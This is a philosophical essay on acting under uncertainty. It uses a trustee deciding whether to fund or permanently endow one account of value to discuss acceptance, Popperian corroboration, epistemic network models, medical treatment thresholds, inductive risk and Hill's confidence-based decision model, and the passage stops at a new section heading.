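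Suppose the builder has £90,000 and three subcontractors, whose costs could range from £40,000 to £50,000, £20,000 to £30,000 and £10,000 to £20,000. The top figures add up to £100,000, so if he accepts them he will split the work. A Bayesian would first ask how likely the total is to exceed £90,000. If each cost is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere in its range, the probability is one in six. If running out of money would cost him £30,000, doing all the work at once carries an expected loss of £5,000. Splitting the work is therefore worthwhile if it adds £3,000 to the bill, but not if it adds £8,000. A builder who assumes the top figures would mistakenly split it in the second case too.

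So Jeffrey is right that acceptance can lead people into mistakes that the full calculation would avoid, but people can rarely do the full calculation. The builder would need a probability for every cost and a price for every kind of delay, and the trustee would need to compare the value of relieving suffering with that of extending knowledge. Acceptance also lets people work together. Five members of a charitable board whose credences in A range from 0.4 to 0.8 share no single credence to put in their guidelines, but they can all accept A for this year's grants. Bratman connects this need for settled premises to his theory of intention.

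Acceptance still depends partly on credence. If the builder notices that splitting the work would cost £8,000, he should stop using his shortcut, for the reason Jeffrey would give. Likewise, the trustee can reasonably accept A only in decisions where roughly weighing her credences and the stakes would lead to much the same choice.

### Acting on what has survived criticism

Popper gave similar advice without appealing to probability. He denied that evidence ever makes a general theory more likely to be true, because he rejected induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Observations can refute a theory, and Popper called a theory well corroborated when it had survived severe tests. He held that people should not *rely* on any theory, since nobody can show that one is true. But they have to act, and he thought they should *prefer* the best-tested theory as a basis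 for action, because it looks best after critical discussion. He said he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion.

In *Rational Prediction*, Wesley Salmon (1981) argues that Popper's corroboration gives no reason to choose one theory over another when acting. Salmon points out that countless generalisations fit everything anyone has observed but disagree about tomorrow, so rational prediction requires a rational way of choosing among them. Popper offers corroboration, but he also calls it "a critical report on the quality of past performance" and insists that it predicts nothing. If so, it is no guide to which theory will do better tomorrow, and Popper could treat it as one only by relying on induction, which he rejects.

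John Watkins, a follower of Popper, replied that someone forced to choose between two theories should take the better corroborated one because he has nothing else to go on. Salmon pointed out that he could also toss a coin or pick the theory with fewer letters. Watkins must mean that there is no other *rational* basis, but even if every other basis is irrational, it doesn't follow that corroboration is a rational one. Popper's remark that no method is more rational than criticism has the same weakness, because a sceptic who thinks all methods equally unfounded could also say that no method is more rational than consulting fortune cookies. In *How I Almost Solved the Problem of Induction*, Watkins distinguished a theoretical scientist's choice between theories from a practical decision-maker's. He still thought he had a viable solution for the scientist.

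Popper also argued from the proposed action. He reasoned that a rational agent wants her plan to survive criticism, and critics will use the best-tested theories, so a plan that ignores those theories will not survive. He anticipated the question of why critics should use those theories, and answered that people should adopt critical methods that have themselves withstood criticism. Salmon objects that this assumes the policy in dispute.

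David Miller, who worked with Popper, develops the idea of criticising plans in *Some Hard Questions for Critical Rationalism* (2014). He says that in practical life people use theories to criticise proposals for action, not as a basis for action, so they do not first have to decide which theory to prefer. An engineer can use a law of mechanics to rule out many bridge designs, though not to determine which bridge to build. The engineer does not have to argue that the law will probably go on holding.

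This works when only one proposal survives criticism. Miller concedes that his school has no developed account of what to do when several survive. The common-sense advice is to choose a plan that people have examined over ones they haven't, or the plan that has succeeded most often. Miller says that perhaps the hardest question for his view is whether it can support such advice. The trustee has this problem, because both A and B have survived a great deal of criticism.

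Alan Musgrave defends Popper differently, by distinguishing a reason for believing something from a reason for the thing believed (Musgrave 2006, in *Responses*). He thinks that if a theory has survived determined criticism, that is a reason to believe it for now, even though it doesn't show that the theory is true or even probable. If the theory later turns out to be false, the person who believed it was wrong but not unreasonable. Musgrave's *How Popper [Might Have] Solved the Problem of Induction* traces the whole problem to the assumption that it is only reasonable to believe what one can justify. He says people tacitly make this assumption when they accuse Popper of smuggling in induction.

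Mayo (2006) objects that the theory that has best survived criticism may have had very little serious criticism. Salmon illustrates this with a story about a physicist on a plane who told a boy that his helium balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. A flight attendant bet that it wouldn't, and lost. The theory that loose objects move towards the back had presumably survived all her previous take-offs, but hardly any of them can have tested it against something lighter than air. Schramm, in *Methodological Objectivism and Critical Rationalist 'Induction'*, presents the disagreement as a dilemma. Popper's philosophy leaves the problem of induction unsolved on Miller's reading, and is itself a kind of induction on Musgrave's.

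Danny Frederick thinks Popper should have claimed less. In *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, Frederick (2020) points out that Popper wants scientists to try to refute the best-tested theory, which means trying to do things that are impossible according to that theory. Galileo, for example, built a telescope although the best optical theory of his day ruled it out. Frederick concludes that reason permits people to act on the best-tested theory and also to act against it. But Galileo risked only some time and glass, while someone who jumped out of a tenth-storey window to refute the law of falling bodies would risk death. Frederick sensibly notes that there are other ways to try to refute that law, but permission alone doesn't explain why jumping is a bad one. That depends on how bad it would be to be wrong and how likely that is.

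Salmon's objection therefore succeeds against Popper's strict position, but the trustee can take Popper's advice without accepting that position. She already lets evidence raise and lower her credences, so she can say that A is the more probable of the two accounts. She also needs induction in her work, since she expects a clinic that treated patients well last year to do so next year. A itself makes no such prediction, because whether suffering is bad does not depend on what happens next week. The claim that A will survive next year's arguments, however, is partly a prediction. She can keep Popper's contrast between relying on a theory and preferring it, and Mayo's question of how hard anyone has tried to find fault with A.

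### Advocates and early agreement

Researchers often defend a theory in print for decades while admitting that it may well be false. The philosopher Fleisher describes a leading Oxford researcher named Larson who argues for his theory against many capable opponents. When someone asks how confident he is in it, Larson gives a figure too low to count as belief. Fleisher thinks it would be wrong to call him irrational, and proposes that his attitude is *endorsement*, a resilient but provisional kind of acceptance that involves advocating the theory.

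Bratman's builder accepts claims for practical reasons. The reasons for endorsing a theory are mostly epistemic, but they include more than evidence that it is true. For example, inquiry goes better when different people pursue different theories. If every researcher worked on whichever theory looked slightly better this year, nobody would find out whether the other one was right.

Kevin Zollman has modelled this danger, using stomach ulcers as his historical example. In 1954 a large study of stomach biopsies found no bacteria, and most doctors gave up the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and turned out to be right. In Zollman's simulations, each member of a small community repeatedly tries whichever of two methods she thinks is better, then updates her credences using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. The methods'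 chances of success differed by only 0.001, and each member ran 1,000 trials a round.

Suppose six doctors know that an old treatment works for 50 per cent of patients, and that a new one works for either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. The new one is in fact better. Three doctors have credences of 0.52, 0.54 and 0.56 that the new treatment is better, so they try it, while the other three stick with the old one. In the first round, the three doctors using the new treatment each give it to 1,000 patients, and it works for 519, 480 and 470 of them, a total of 1,469 out of 3,000. A total that low or lower would occur about one time in nine.

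The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Formal Epistemology* describes two networks of six doctors who start with the same credences and meet the same evidence, though only one network finds the truth. In the first, all six share all their results, and Bayes' rule lowers the most hopeful doctor's credence that the new treatment is better from 0.56 to just under 0.50. Everyone now prefers the old treatment, whose success rate they already know, so nobody will produce any more evidence about the new one. In the second, the doctors sit in a ring and each hears only from the two beside her, with the three who tried the new treatment in alternate seats. None of those three hears the others' results, so if the doctor who started at 0.52 is the one with 519 successes, her credence rises to about 0.56 and she keeps using the new treatment.

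In *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), Zollman found that communities whose members knew less about one another's results were in some contexts more reliable, but took longer to reach a conclusion. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), he found that extreme starting beliefs could also keep both competing methods in use, since a stubborn researcher does not give up on a method after one bad round. But when a community had both limited communication and extreme beliefs, the disagreement lasted indefinitely and the community never settled on the better method, so these results support stubbornness only up to a point.

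These results also depend heavily on the values chosen for the models. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tried different ones in *In Epistemic Networks Is Less Really More* (2015), and found that limiting communication helps only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data and methods that are nearly as good as each other. The gap between the methods matters because a small one makes misleading results more likely. A treatment that works 50.1 per cent of the time will have fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 trials about 46 per cent of the time. If it works 55 per cent of the time, that will happen less than once in a thousand, so there is little danger in sharing results with everyone.

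Zollman's effect may not extend to questions about value, even though they are hard and evidence about them accumulates slowly. His doctors get independent trials with a known relation to the truth, and moral philosophers have nothing comparable. The models still give some support to Fleisher's claim that a community can benefit from members who are more committed than their credences suggest, but they don't show that such a member should stake someone else's money on her theory. Larson helps inquiry by producing arguments that others can assess. The trustee would do the same by publishing the case for A, and signing over the endowment would add little to that contribution.

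### Assent without degrees

All this assumes that belief comes in degrees, which John Henry Newman denied. John Locke had written in the seventeenth century that a lover of truth holds no proposition with more assurance than the evidence warrants, which implies that assent can be stronger or weaker. Newman replied in *An Essay in Aid of a Grammar of Assent* (1870) that inference has degrees but assent does not. In his view, a person either assents to the proposition that Great Britain is an island or doesn't. If she thinks it will probably rain, she assents fully to the proposition that rain is probable, not partially to the proposition that it will rain.

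Newman also observed that people go on assenting to a claim long after they have forgotten their reasons for it, and sometimes stop assenting although they can still recite those reasons. He added that Locke broke his own rule by allowing that people assent to some merely probable claims as firmly as to proven ones.

These are good observations about how people think, but they don't show that it is a mistake to give each claim a single number. Someone may assent without reservation to the claims that Britain is an island and that her sister is at home this evening, yet be willing to bet far more on the first. Newman would have to say that she also assents to two different claims about probability, which would then serve as credences. His all-or-nothing assent looks more like acceptance, since at any one time the trustee either uses A as a premise or doesn't. But Newman's assent is meant to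 be sincere, while the trustee can accept A even if she thinks it has a 40 per cent chance of being false.

Levi's view that a person can be certain of a claim and still be ready to revise it would let the trustee act wholeheartedly on her best account of value without becoming a dogmatist, but it raises a different difficulty. For Levi, inquiry aims to add claims to one's stock of full beliefs, and a person gives a full belief credence 1. Bayes' rule can never lower that credence, because every rival has credence 0 and 0 multiplied by anything is still 0. So Levi added another way to change one's mind. When an observation contradicts a full belief, or a rival theory deserves consideration, a person can remove the belief from her stock and then weigh it against its rivals.

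He also proposed a rule for when to become certain. The inquirer lists *n* rival answers and chooses a number *q*, above 0 and no higher than 1, which is higher the more she is willing to risk error for an informative answer. She then rejects every answer whose credence is below *q*/*n*. Suppose the trustee gives A a credence of 0.6, B 0.3, and the catch-all, that nobody has yet formulated the right account, 0.1. If she sets *q* at 1, the threshold is a third, so she rejects B and the catch-all and becomes certain of A. At 0.8 the threshold is about 0.27, and she rejects only the catch-all. She keeps all three answers only if *q* is 0.3 or lower.

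Levi's separation of certainty from dogmatism seems right, but certainty still affects what a person does while she holds it. If the trustee gives A credence 1, she sees no serious possibility that the permanent endowment will serve the wrong end, so that risk gives her no reason to prefer yearly grants. She may sign the deed before she is ready to reconsider A. If she accepts A only as a premise for this year's grants, her 0.4 credence in the alternatives still counts when she decides whether to sign.

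### Twenty years on the same premise

Cohen's juror needs her premise only until the trial ends, but the trustee may use A every working day for twenty years, and her credence in it may not stay the same. Blaise Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to act as if they already did, by taking holy water and having masses said, because he expected the habit to lead to belief.

Psychologists have tested something similar over much shorter periods. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith had students spend an hour on dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The students paid $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable than those paid $20 did. Festinger proposed that people who say something they don't believe, without much excuse, feel discomfort and reduce it by coming to believe what they said.

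A replication of a later version of the experiment, published in 2024, involved 39 laboratories and almost 4,900 participants. Two groups wrote essays in favour of raising tuition fees, one with more freedom to refuse than the other, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Festinger's theory predicts that the group with more freedom will change their attitudes more, but they didn't. Both groups that argued for the increase did become more favourable to it than the third group. So arguing for a view may shift people towards it, though perhaps because they think of good arguments rather than for Festinger's reason. Writing an essay on tuition fees is very different from running a trust for two decades, so this evidence shows only that the worry is reasonable. The trustee writes an annual report explaining why A's projects deserve support, and rarely has reason to write the case for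 B.

Some change in her credence would be proper. If she funds the relief of suffering for twenty years, she will learn things about suffering that she couldn't have learnt from books, and they may bear on whether A is right. The problem is a rise in credence that comes only from using A as a premise again and again.

It helps to have occasions for reasoning without the premise. A defence barrister can spend a career arguing from the innocence of clients she suspects are guilty, but after each case she is free to reason without that assumption. If the trustee only ever reasons from A, Horwich's question applies to her too, because nothing she does will distinguish her from a believer. A friend with his own money to give away might ask her how likely A is to be true, and she could answer from her credence instead of her guidelines. If she says 0.9 but can't think of any argument or experience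 that raised her credence from 0.6, she has probably become more confident just because she is used to A.

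## How much confidence an action needs

The trustee has a credence of 0.6 in A, accepts A for this year's grants, and has not signed the deed. Whether that combination makes sense depends on how much she would gain by acting on A if it is right and lose if it is wrong.

### The threshold

Let G be how much better things go if she acts on A and A is true, compared with not acting, and let L be how much worse they go if she acts and A is false. If her credence in A is *c*, the expected value of acting is *c* × G − (1 − *c*) × L. Not acting has a value of zero, because she measures G and L from it. So acting is better when *c* × G is greater than (1 − *c*) × L, which is the same as saying that

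*c* > L / (G + L).

Suppose she compares a year's grant with leaving the money in the bank, and puts G at 2 and L at 1. The threshold is a third, and her 0.6 is well above it. The expected value of the grant is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Then she compares signing the deed with continuing to make yearly grants. If A is true, the deed adds only some security, because the grants would have served A anyway, so she puts G at 1. If A is false, the deed commits the money to the wrong purpose forever, so she puts L at 9. The threshold is now 0.9, which is above her 0.6, and the expected value of signing is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3. She should make the grant but not sign the deed.

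A credence below one half can be enough to justify an action. The experience account of what makes a life go well had a credence of 0.4, which would justify a grant with a threshold of one third. The threshold depends only on the ratio of L to G, so multiplying both by a thousand doesn't change it.

The numbers in the formula are hard to get. "A is false" covers both B and the catch-all, so L should be an average of the losses under each, weighted by how likely each is. She can't work out the loss under an account that nobody has formulated, so L is partly a guess. A separate problem is that accounts that differ on what is valuable may also differ on how large G and L are.

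### Treat, test or wait

Doctors have used this rule for decades, because they often have to decide whether to treat someone who may not have the disease. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between evidence, which comes in degrees, and treatment, which a doctor either starts or doesn't. Here G is the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and L is the harm of treating one who hasn't. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it is not very probable. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that chemotherapy is so toxic that doctors want to be nearly certain of the diagnosis before using it.

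*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* subtracts the monetary cost of treatment from the benefit to an ill patient and adds it to the loss to a healthy one. If the benefit G is 3 and the loss L is 1, the threshold is 0.25. A cost of 0.5 changes G to 2.5 and L to 1.5, which raises the threshold to 0.375.

A doctor can often order a test before deciding whether to treat. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, she should treat without testing. Between the two, she should test and let the result decide.

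Suppose G is 3 and L is 1, and a harmless, free test detects 80 per cent of people with the disease and clears 90 per cent of those without it. If the probability of disease is 0.04, a positive result raises it to 0.25, the point at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Anyone who starts below 0.04 will stay below 0.25 even after a positive result. If the probability is 0.6, a negative result lowers it to 0.25, so anyone who starts above 0.6 should have the treatment whatever the test shows. The doctor should therefore test when the probability is between 0.04 and 0.6. This range narrows if the test is painful or expensive.

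A test can be accurate and still be useless for a particular decision. A book from the National Academies Press describes a case in which the probability of disease is 0.98 if an exercise test is abnormal and 0.76 if it is normal. Many physicians would skip the test because they would treat the patient at either probability. The range of probabilities in which testing is worthwhile can also come out too narrow if the calculation treats every result as either positive or negative. Many tests give a graded reading, and the best cut-off depends on how probable the disease was beforehand. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that ignoring this leads doctors to test too little.

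When doctors say how probable a disease must be before they would treat it, their threshold can be very different from the calculated one. De Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, reviewed five studies of tuberculosis. In one, 28 health professionals in Rwanda gave an average threshold of 52.5 per cent when asked directly. The threshold calculated from their own estimates of the harms was 2.8 per cent, and the one calculated from published figures was 2.7 per cent. In India, Pakistan and Bangladesh, 242 professionals gave a typical threshold of 25 per cent, while their own estimates implied 2.9 per cent.

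In Rwanda, the estimates of harm were close to the published figures, so the gap there seems to arise when people combine them. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that doctors consider it worse to cause a death by treating than to allow one by not treating, and they also mention regret. Adding cost and regret to the calculation raised the Rwandan threshold to 11.9 per cent but slightly lowered the South Asian one, to 2.0 per cent, so regret can't be most of the explanation. The doctors may care about something the calculation omits, such as the strain on a crowded clinic, or they may be bad at combining the numbers in their heads.

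A South African study inferred thresholds from doctors' choices in imaginary cases of patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. For outpatients with possible lung tuberculosis, the threshold was 74.5 per cent if the patient was stable and 29.1 per cent if not. So the doctors did respond to the greater danger of waiting, as the rule requires. The trustee could learn from both results. If she feels that she needs to be 90 per cent sure before making a yearly grant, she should write down G and L and check whether they justify that threshold. If they don't, either she has left out a loss or her feeling is unreliable.

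### Who should weigh the cost of error?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists have to make value judgements as part of their work. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner thought we should want much more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Philosophers now call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

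Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists should report probabilities instead of accepting hypotheses. In the glue example, suppose the chemist has a credence of 0.95 that the glue will hold. Under the threshold rule, a toymaker who would lose nine times as much from a failure as she would gain from a success has a threshold of 0.9, so she should use the glue. An aircraft manufacturer who would lose 99 times as much as it would gain has a threshold of 0.99 and should not use it, so no single decision by the chemist to accept or reject the hypothesis could suit them both.

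Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.95 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.95. Jeffrey could answer that having a credence is different from accepting a claim about it. That seems right about the chemist's state of mind, but she also makes many choices before she arrives at a figure. The philosopher Heather Douglas (2000) describes pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers on three occasions and disagreed about which showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as tumours leads to more false alarms about a chemical but fewer missed dangers. It is hard to decide whether to count them without some view about which mistake is worse.

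The trustee has to both estimate the probability and decide how to act on it, but she should keep the two tasks separate as far as she can. If she lowers her credence in A from 0.6 to 0.5 because she fears an irrevocable mistake, and then also uses a high L, she has counted the same danger twice.

### Two patients at two-thirds

Jeffrey's chemist gives her customers a single number, but Hill, in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, describes two patients for whom a single number may not be enough. A doctor has a credence of 2/3 that a man has a disease that calls for invasive treatment, and all his tests support that figure. She also has a credence of 2/3 that a woman has the disease, but the woman's tests contradict one another and the figure is only a best guess. If G and L are the same for both patients, the threshold rule gives the same answer for both. Hill asks whether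 it would be unreasonable for the doctor to be more cautious about the woman.

Peirce had already said that properly describing a state of belief requires "not one number but two", the second depending on how much knowledge the first is based on. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) between the *balance* of evidence, or how far it favours a claim, and its *weight*, or roughly how much of it there is. New evidence can add weight without changing the balance.

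The philosopher Brian Skyrms explained the difference by *resilience*, which is how little a credence would change in response to new information. For example, one drug might have been tried on a single patient, who recovered, and another on 298 patients, of whom 199 recovered. Laplace's rule, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials before dividing, gives a credence of 2/3 for each drug that the next patient will recover. If that patient doesn't recover, the credence falls to 0.5 for the first drug but only to about 0.664 for the second.

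James Joyce, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, pointed out that a person's other credences show the difference in weight. After 298 patients, nearly all her credence is in recovery rates close to 2/3. After one patient, it is spread over almost the whole range from 0 to 1. So exact credences can represent the weight of her evidence, but that weight makes no difference to her choice if she has to decide immediately and only the next patient is at stake. In later work, Joyce argued that someone with very little evidence should have a range of credences instead of an exact one.

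Many people let the weight of evidence affect their choices. Suppose one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people often prefer to bet on the known urn, whichever colour wins. No single set of credences can explain this. Someone who prefers the known urn when red wins must have a credence below one half that a ball drawn from the unknown urn will be red. If she also prefers the known urn when black wins, her credence in black must be below one half too, but the two credences have to add up to 1.

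Climate scientists report something like Peirce's second number. Hill (2025), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change on how much the world would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The panel has high confidence that the figure is likely between 2.5 and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely below 5°C. A government that used only the probabilities would ignore this difference in confidence.

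### Hill's model

In *Confidence and decision*, Hill (2013) proposes that the more is at stake, the more confidence a person should have in a belief before relying on it.

In the model, a person's beliefs are a series of nested sets of probabilities, which Hill calls a *confidence ranking*. For a single claim, each set can be treated as a range of credences. The narrowest range might be a single best estimate. Wider ranges correspond to higher levels of confidence, because a person can be surer that the right figure is between 0.3 and 0.85 than that it is between 0.55 and 0.65. Hill compares this to a scientific community with a few leading researchers at the centre, then all the professors, then everyone active in the field. The community believes something without much confidence if only the leaders agree on it, and is very confident if everyone does.

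The person also needs a rule that assigns a set to each decision and never assigns a narrower set when the stakes are higher. Hill calls this rule a *cautiousness coefficient*. In the version he studies most closely, the stakes of an action depend on its worst possible outcome. He allows other measures of stakes, such as the gap between the best and worst outcomes.

Finally, she needs a way to choose once she has the set. One cautious rule is to calculate the expected value of an action using each probability in the set, and keep the lowest result. She does this for every option, using the set that its stakes require, and picks the option whose lowest result is highest. In symbols, the value of an action *f* is

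min EU<sub>p</sub>(*f*), taken over every *p* in D(*f*),

where EU<sub>p</sub>(*f*) is the expected utility of *f* according to the probabilities *p*, and D(*f*) is the set that the cautiousness coefficient assigns to *f*.

Hill's main example is a regional governor who has to decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. His experts disagree somewhat, but he settles on a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 that the fumes will reach the fields, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the site. The chance that its pollen will reach other farms is the same, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times greater. The governor will no longer rely on the estimate.

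Hill makes this exact by turning the projects into bets on an urn with a million balls. The governor knows for certain that at least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. His advisers estimate that at most ten are red. The small bet wins $10,000 if he draws a blue ball and loses $1 million if he draws a red one, and the large bet multiplies both sums by a thousand. Either bet is worth taking only if the probability of blue is above a threshold of 100/101, or about 0.9901. The advisers' estimate puts that probability at 0.99999 or more, which is high enough, but what he knows for certain allows it to be as low as 0.99, which is just too low. If he relies on his advisers for the small bet but only on what he knows for certain for the large one, he will take the small bet and decline the large one.

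The trustee might do the same. Suppose her range for A is 0.55 to 0.65 at the level of confidence she requires for a small grant, and 0.3 to 0.85 at the level she requires before giving away a large part of the capital. In both cases, G is 2 and L is 1 for each unit of money. The worst-case expected value of the small grant is 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.65 per unit, so she makes it. For the large grant, it is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 per unit, so she declines, although G and L are the same and her best estimate for A is still 0.6.

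The threshold for both grants is a third, and she compares it with the lowest credence in the relevant range instead of her best estimate. For a project that gains 2 if A is false and loses 1 if A is true, she uses the highest credence. At high stakes that is 0.85, so the project's worst-case value is 0.15 × 2 − 0.85 × 1 = −0.55 per unit. She would turn that down too, so she is unwilling to stake a large sum on A or against it.

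Hill also considers a less decisive rule, under which she prefers an action only if it has the higher expected value for every probability in the set. The large grant's expected value ranges from −0.1 to 1.55 per unit depending on the probability, so the rule favors neither making it nor declining it, and she has to choose in some other way.

The sets can change as evidence comes in. Hill (2021) proposes in *Updating confidence in beliefs* that when new information conflicts with what a person believes, she should give up the beliefs she holds with less confidence and keep the others. A surprise might therefore force the trustee to replace the range of 0.55 to 0.65 with 0.3 to 0.85 for every decision. Under the cautious rule, she would then have to stop making even small grants on these terms.

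### Bets that lose and plans that change

The coins example showed that someone with the wrong rule for changing her credences can end up with bets that lose money whatever happens. Hill's agent doesn't act on a single set of credences, but Hill argues that she can still avoid such losses. The usual argument against her assumes that everyone has one price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black and at least 20 white ones. A person could reasonably pay no more than $0.1 million for a ticket worth $1 million if the next ball is black, and refuse to sell the ticket for less than $0.8 million. Between these prices she neither buys nor sells, and nobody can use her prices to build a set of bets that is certain to lose her money.

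The argument also assumes that her prices don't depend on the size of the bet. Hill thinks she may reasonably pay more than 10 cents for a ticket worth $1, even though she would pay only $0.1 million for the large one. Dropping this assumption doesn't expose her to a sure loss either, as long as she accepts at low stakes any odds she accepts at high ones, so this objection fails.

A more serious objection is that such a person may make plans she will not carry out. *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity* (Hill 2020) describes an investor waiting for the results of a drug trial. She knows that the probability of a regular result is 1/3, but not how the remaining 2/3 divides between good and bad. She prefers an investment that pays $10 million if the result is regular to one that pays $10 million if it is good, because she knows the probability of a regular result. But if both investments also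 pay $10 million for a bad result, she prefers the second, because she knows the probability of good or bad is 2/3.

Now suppose she learns that the result isn't bad. The payment for a bad result no longer matters, so in both cases she faces the same choice between $10 million if the result is regular and $10 million if it is good. Whichever she prefers, she goes against one of her earlier preferences.

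Hill replies that this conflict arises only if she expected to learn exactly whether the result was bad. She might instead have thought the company could announce whether it was good, or say nothing. Her earlier preference then had to cover several possibilities and need not match what she would choose in any particular one. Hill proves that if she did expect to learn exactly whether the result was bad, consistent planning requires her beliefs to have a special form, and people with beliefs of that form don't have the pair of preferences that caused the conflict.

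This shows that she can be cautious about thin evidence and still plan consistently, but only if her beliefs about a drug depend on what the company is going to announce. That seems odd, because the timetable for announcements is not evidence about whether the drug works. Hill also says that any advantage exact credences have in planning may not make up for how badly they handle cases like the two patients.

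His reply about the investor concerns a single fixed set of probabilities, but letting the set vary with the stakes creates another difficulty. If the trustee considers a thousand small grants one at a time, she will make them all, because each has a worst-case value of 0.65, although she would decline a single grant of the same total size. If A is false, the small grants all fail together and she loses just as much. Stopping after the first few would help only if she learnt something in the meantime. To avoid this inconsistency, she has to treat a series of grants that depend on A as one large decision, and she then needs a way to decide how far ahead the series runs.

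The cautious rule also depends on what happens if she does nothing. So far, doing nothing has had a value of 0 whether or not A is true. Suppose instead that its value is −1 if A is true, because suffering goes unrelieved, and 0 if A is false, while the value of acting is 1 if A is true and −1 if it is false. Compared with doing nothing, acting still gains 2 or loses 1. But over the range from 0.3 to 0.85, the worst-case value is −0.4 for acting and −0.85 for doing nothing, so the cautious rule now favours acting. The less decisive rule avoids this problem because it compares the options at each probability, but it still gives no answer. Someone who uses the cautious rule should therefore not treat inaction as safe just because it is familiar.

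### Who sets the level of caution?

Hill's model doesn't determine which set goes with which stakes. Ann and Bob, who have the same beliefs, might both consider a $1 billion bet on drawing a black ball from an urn they know nothing about. Ann uses the whole range of probabilities from 0 to 1, while Bob uses 0.25 to 0.75. Someone might object that the trustee could justify declining almost anything by choosing a wide enough range.

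Hill replies that the link is a value judgement about how willing one is to rely on uncertain beliefs. Like a person's preferences about outcomes, it should not follow from the evidence. He sees this as an advantage for public decisions, because experts can supply the sets and the people who answer to the public can decide how cautious to be. This fits Jeffrey's view that scientists should leave others to judge how bad an error would be, although on Hill's account scientists would report more than a single probability.

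The model rules out some combinations of choices. If a person turns down a gamble when she could lose $50, she can't accept the same gamble with every sum twenty times larger, though she may accept the smaller gamble and turn down the larger one. Hill also proves that, given enough of a person's choices, one can work out both her sets and how she links them to the stakes. So having wide sets is different from being cautious.

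But the trustee wants to know how cautious to be, and being told that it is up to her doesn't help much. She can at least choose the link before she looks at particular projects, so that she can't adjust it to get the answer she wants. She also needs the sets. An engineer can get them from statistics, such as a 95 per cent confidence interval for a minor component and a 99 per cent interval for a nuclear reactor, but nobody has comparable statistics for accounts of value. Hill points out that the model needs only comparisons, such as being surer that one's credence should be above 0.3 than that it should be above 0.55. The trustee can probably make comparisons like these, but she may not be able to say exactly where each range ends.

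### What extra evidence is for

Defenders of exact credences can explain much of this caution without Hill's model. They say thin evidence matters because it leaves more to learn. Suppose a hospital should use a drug only if the chance of recovery is above 0.6. Both drugs in the earlier example pass, since the credence for each is 2/3. If the hospital tries the barely tested drug on another patient and it fails, the credence falls to 0.5 and the hospital should stop using it. One more failure of the other drug would make no practical difference. So it makes sense to run a small trial of the barely tested drug before giving it to thousands of people, even though the two credences are the same.

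This also explains why the doctor should be more careful about the woman whose tests conflict. Another test is more likely to move her probability across the treatment threshold, so she is more likely to be in the range where Pauker and Kassirer recommend testing first. It follows that caution is pointless when no further test is available and the doctor has to decide today, so the doctor should then treat both patients alike. The philosopher John Broome takes this view of climate policy, advising governments that lack firm probabilities to do their best with the ones they have and continue to maximise expected value.

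The governor is harder to explain this way. If he values outcomes in proportion to their size, he has to accept both projects or neither, whatever single credence he uses. He could reject the larger project because its harm might ruin the region and so be more than a thousand times as bad. That reason would apply just as much if he had counted every ball in the urn, but Hill's governor would go ahead if he had counted them and found only ten red ones.

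If the trustee has to decide tonight on a large grant with G at 2 and L at 1, and nothing she could learn later would change the outcome, the two views give her different advice. With exact credences, she should make the grant, because 0.6 is above a third. With Hill's cautious rule and her wider range, she should decline. If her 0.6 rested on ten years of argument, her range at the same level of confidence might be 0.5 to 0.7, and then both views would favour the grant. So the views disagree about whether ten years of argument should affect her decision once there is no more to learn, if her best estimate is still 0.6.

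If she declines, by her best estimate she gives up 0.8 for every unit she doesn't spend. But she knows that an estimate based on an afternoon's reading may be badly wrong. The argument for exact credences is that such an estimate could be too low as easily as too high, and that her credence of 0.6 already reflects this. This seems convincing if she can settle on 0.6. But if she can honestly say only that her credence should be between 0.3 and 0.85, the calculation that gives 0.8 depends on a number she has no good reason to prefer to nearby ones.

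## Following one account of value or hedging across several

The threshold rule needs figures for what the trustee gains if A is true and what she loses if A is false. The examples so far gave both in the same unit. But if A is false because B is true, she measures the gain by A's standard and the loss by B's, and the two may not share a unit.

Suppose the trust owns an archive of unpublished letters by early astronomers. A collector offers to buy it but would let nobody else read it. The money would pay for treating people in chronic pain. On A, the account based on relieving suffering, selling the archive is better than keeping it by 1. On B, the account based on extending knowledge, selling is worse by 10. The trustee doesn't know what an account nobody has formulated would imply, so she treats the catch-all as neutral. Her credences are still 0.6 in A, 0.3 in B and 0.1 in the catch-all.

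### My favourite theory

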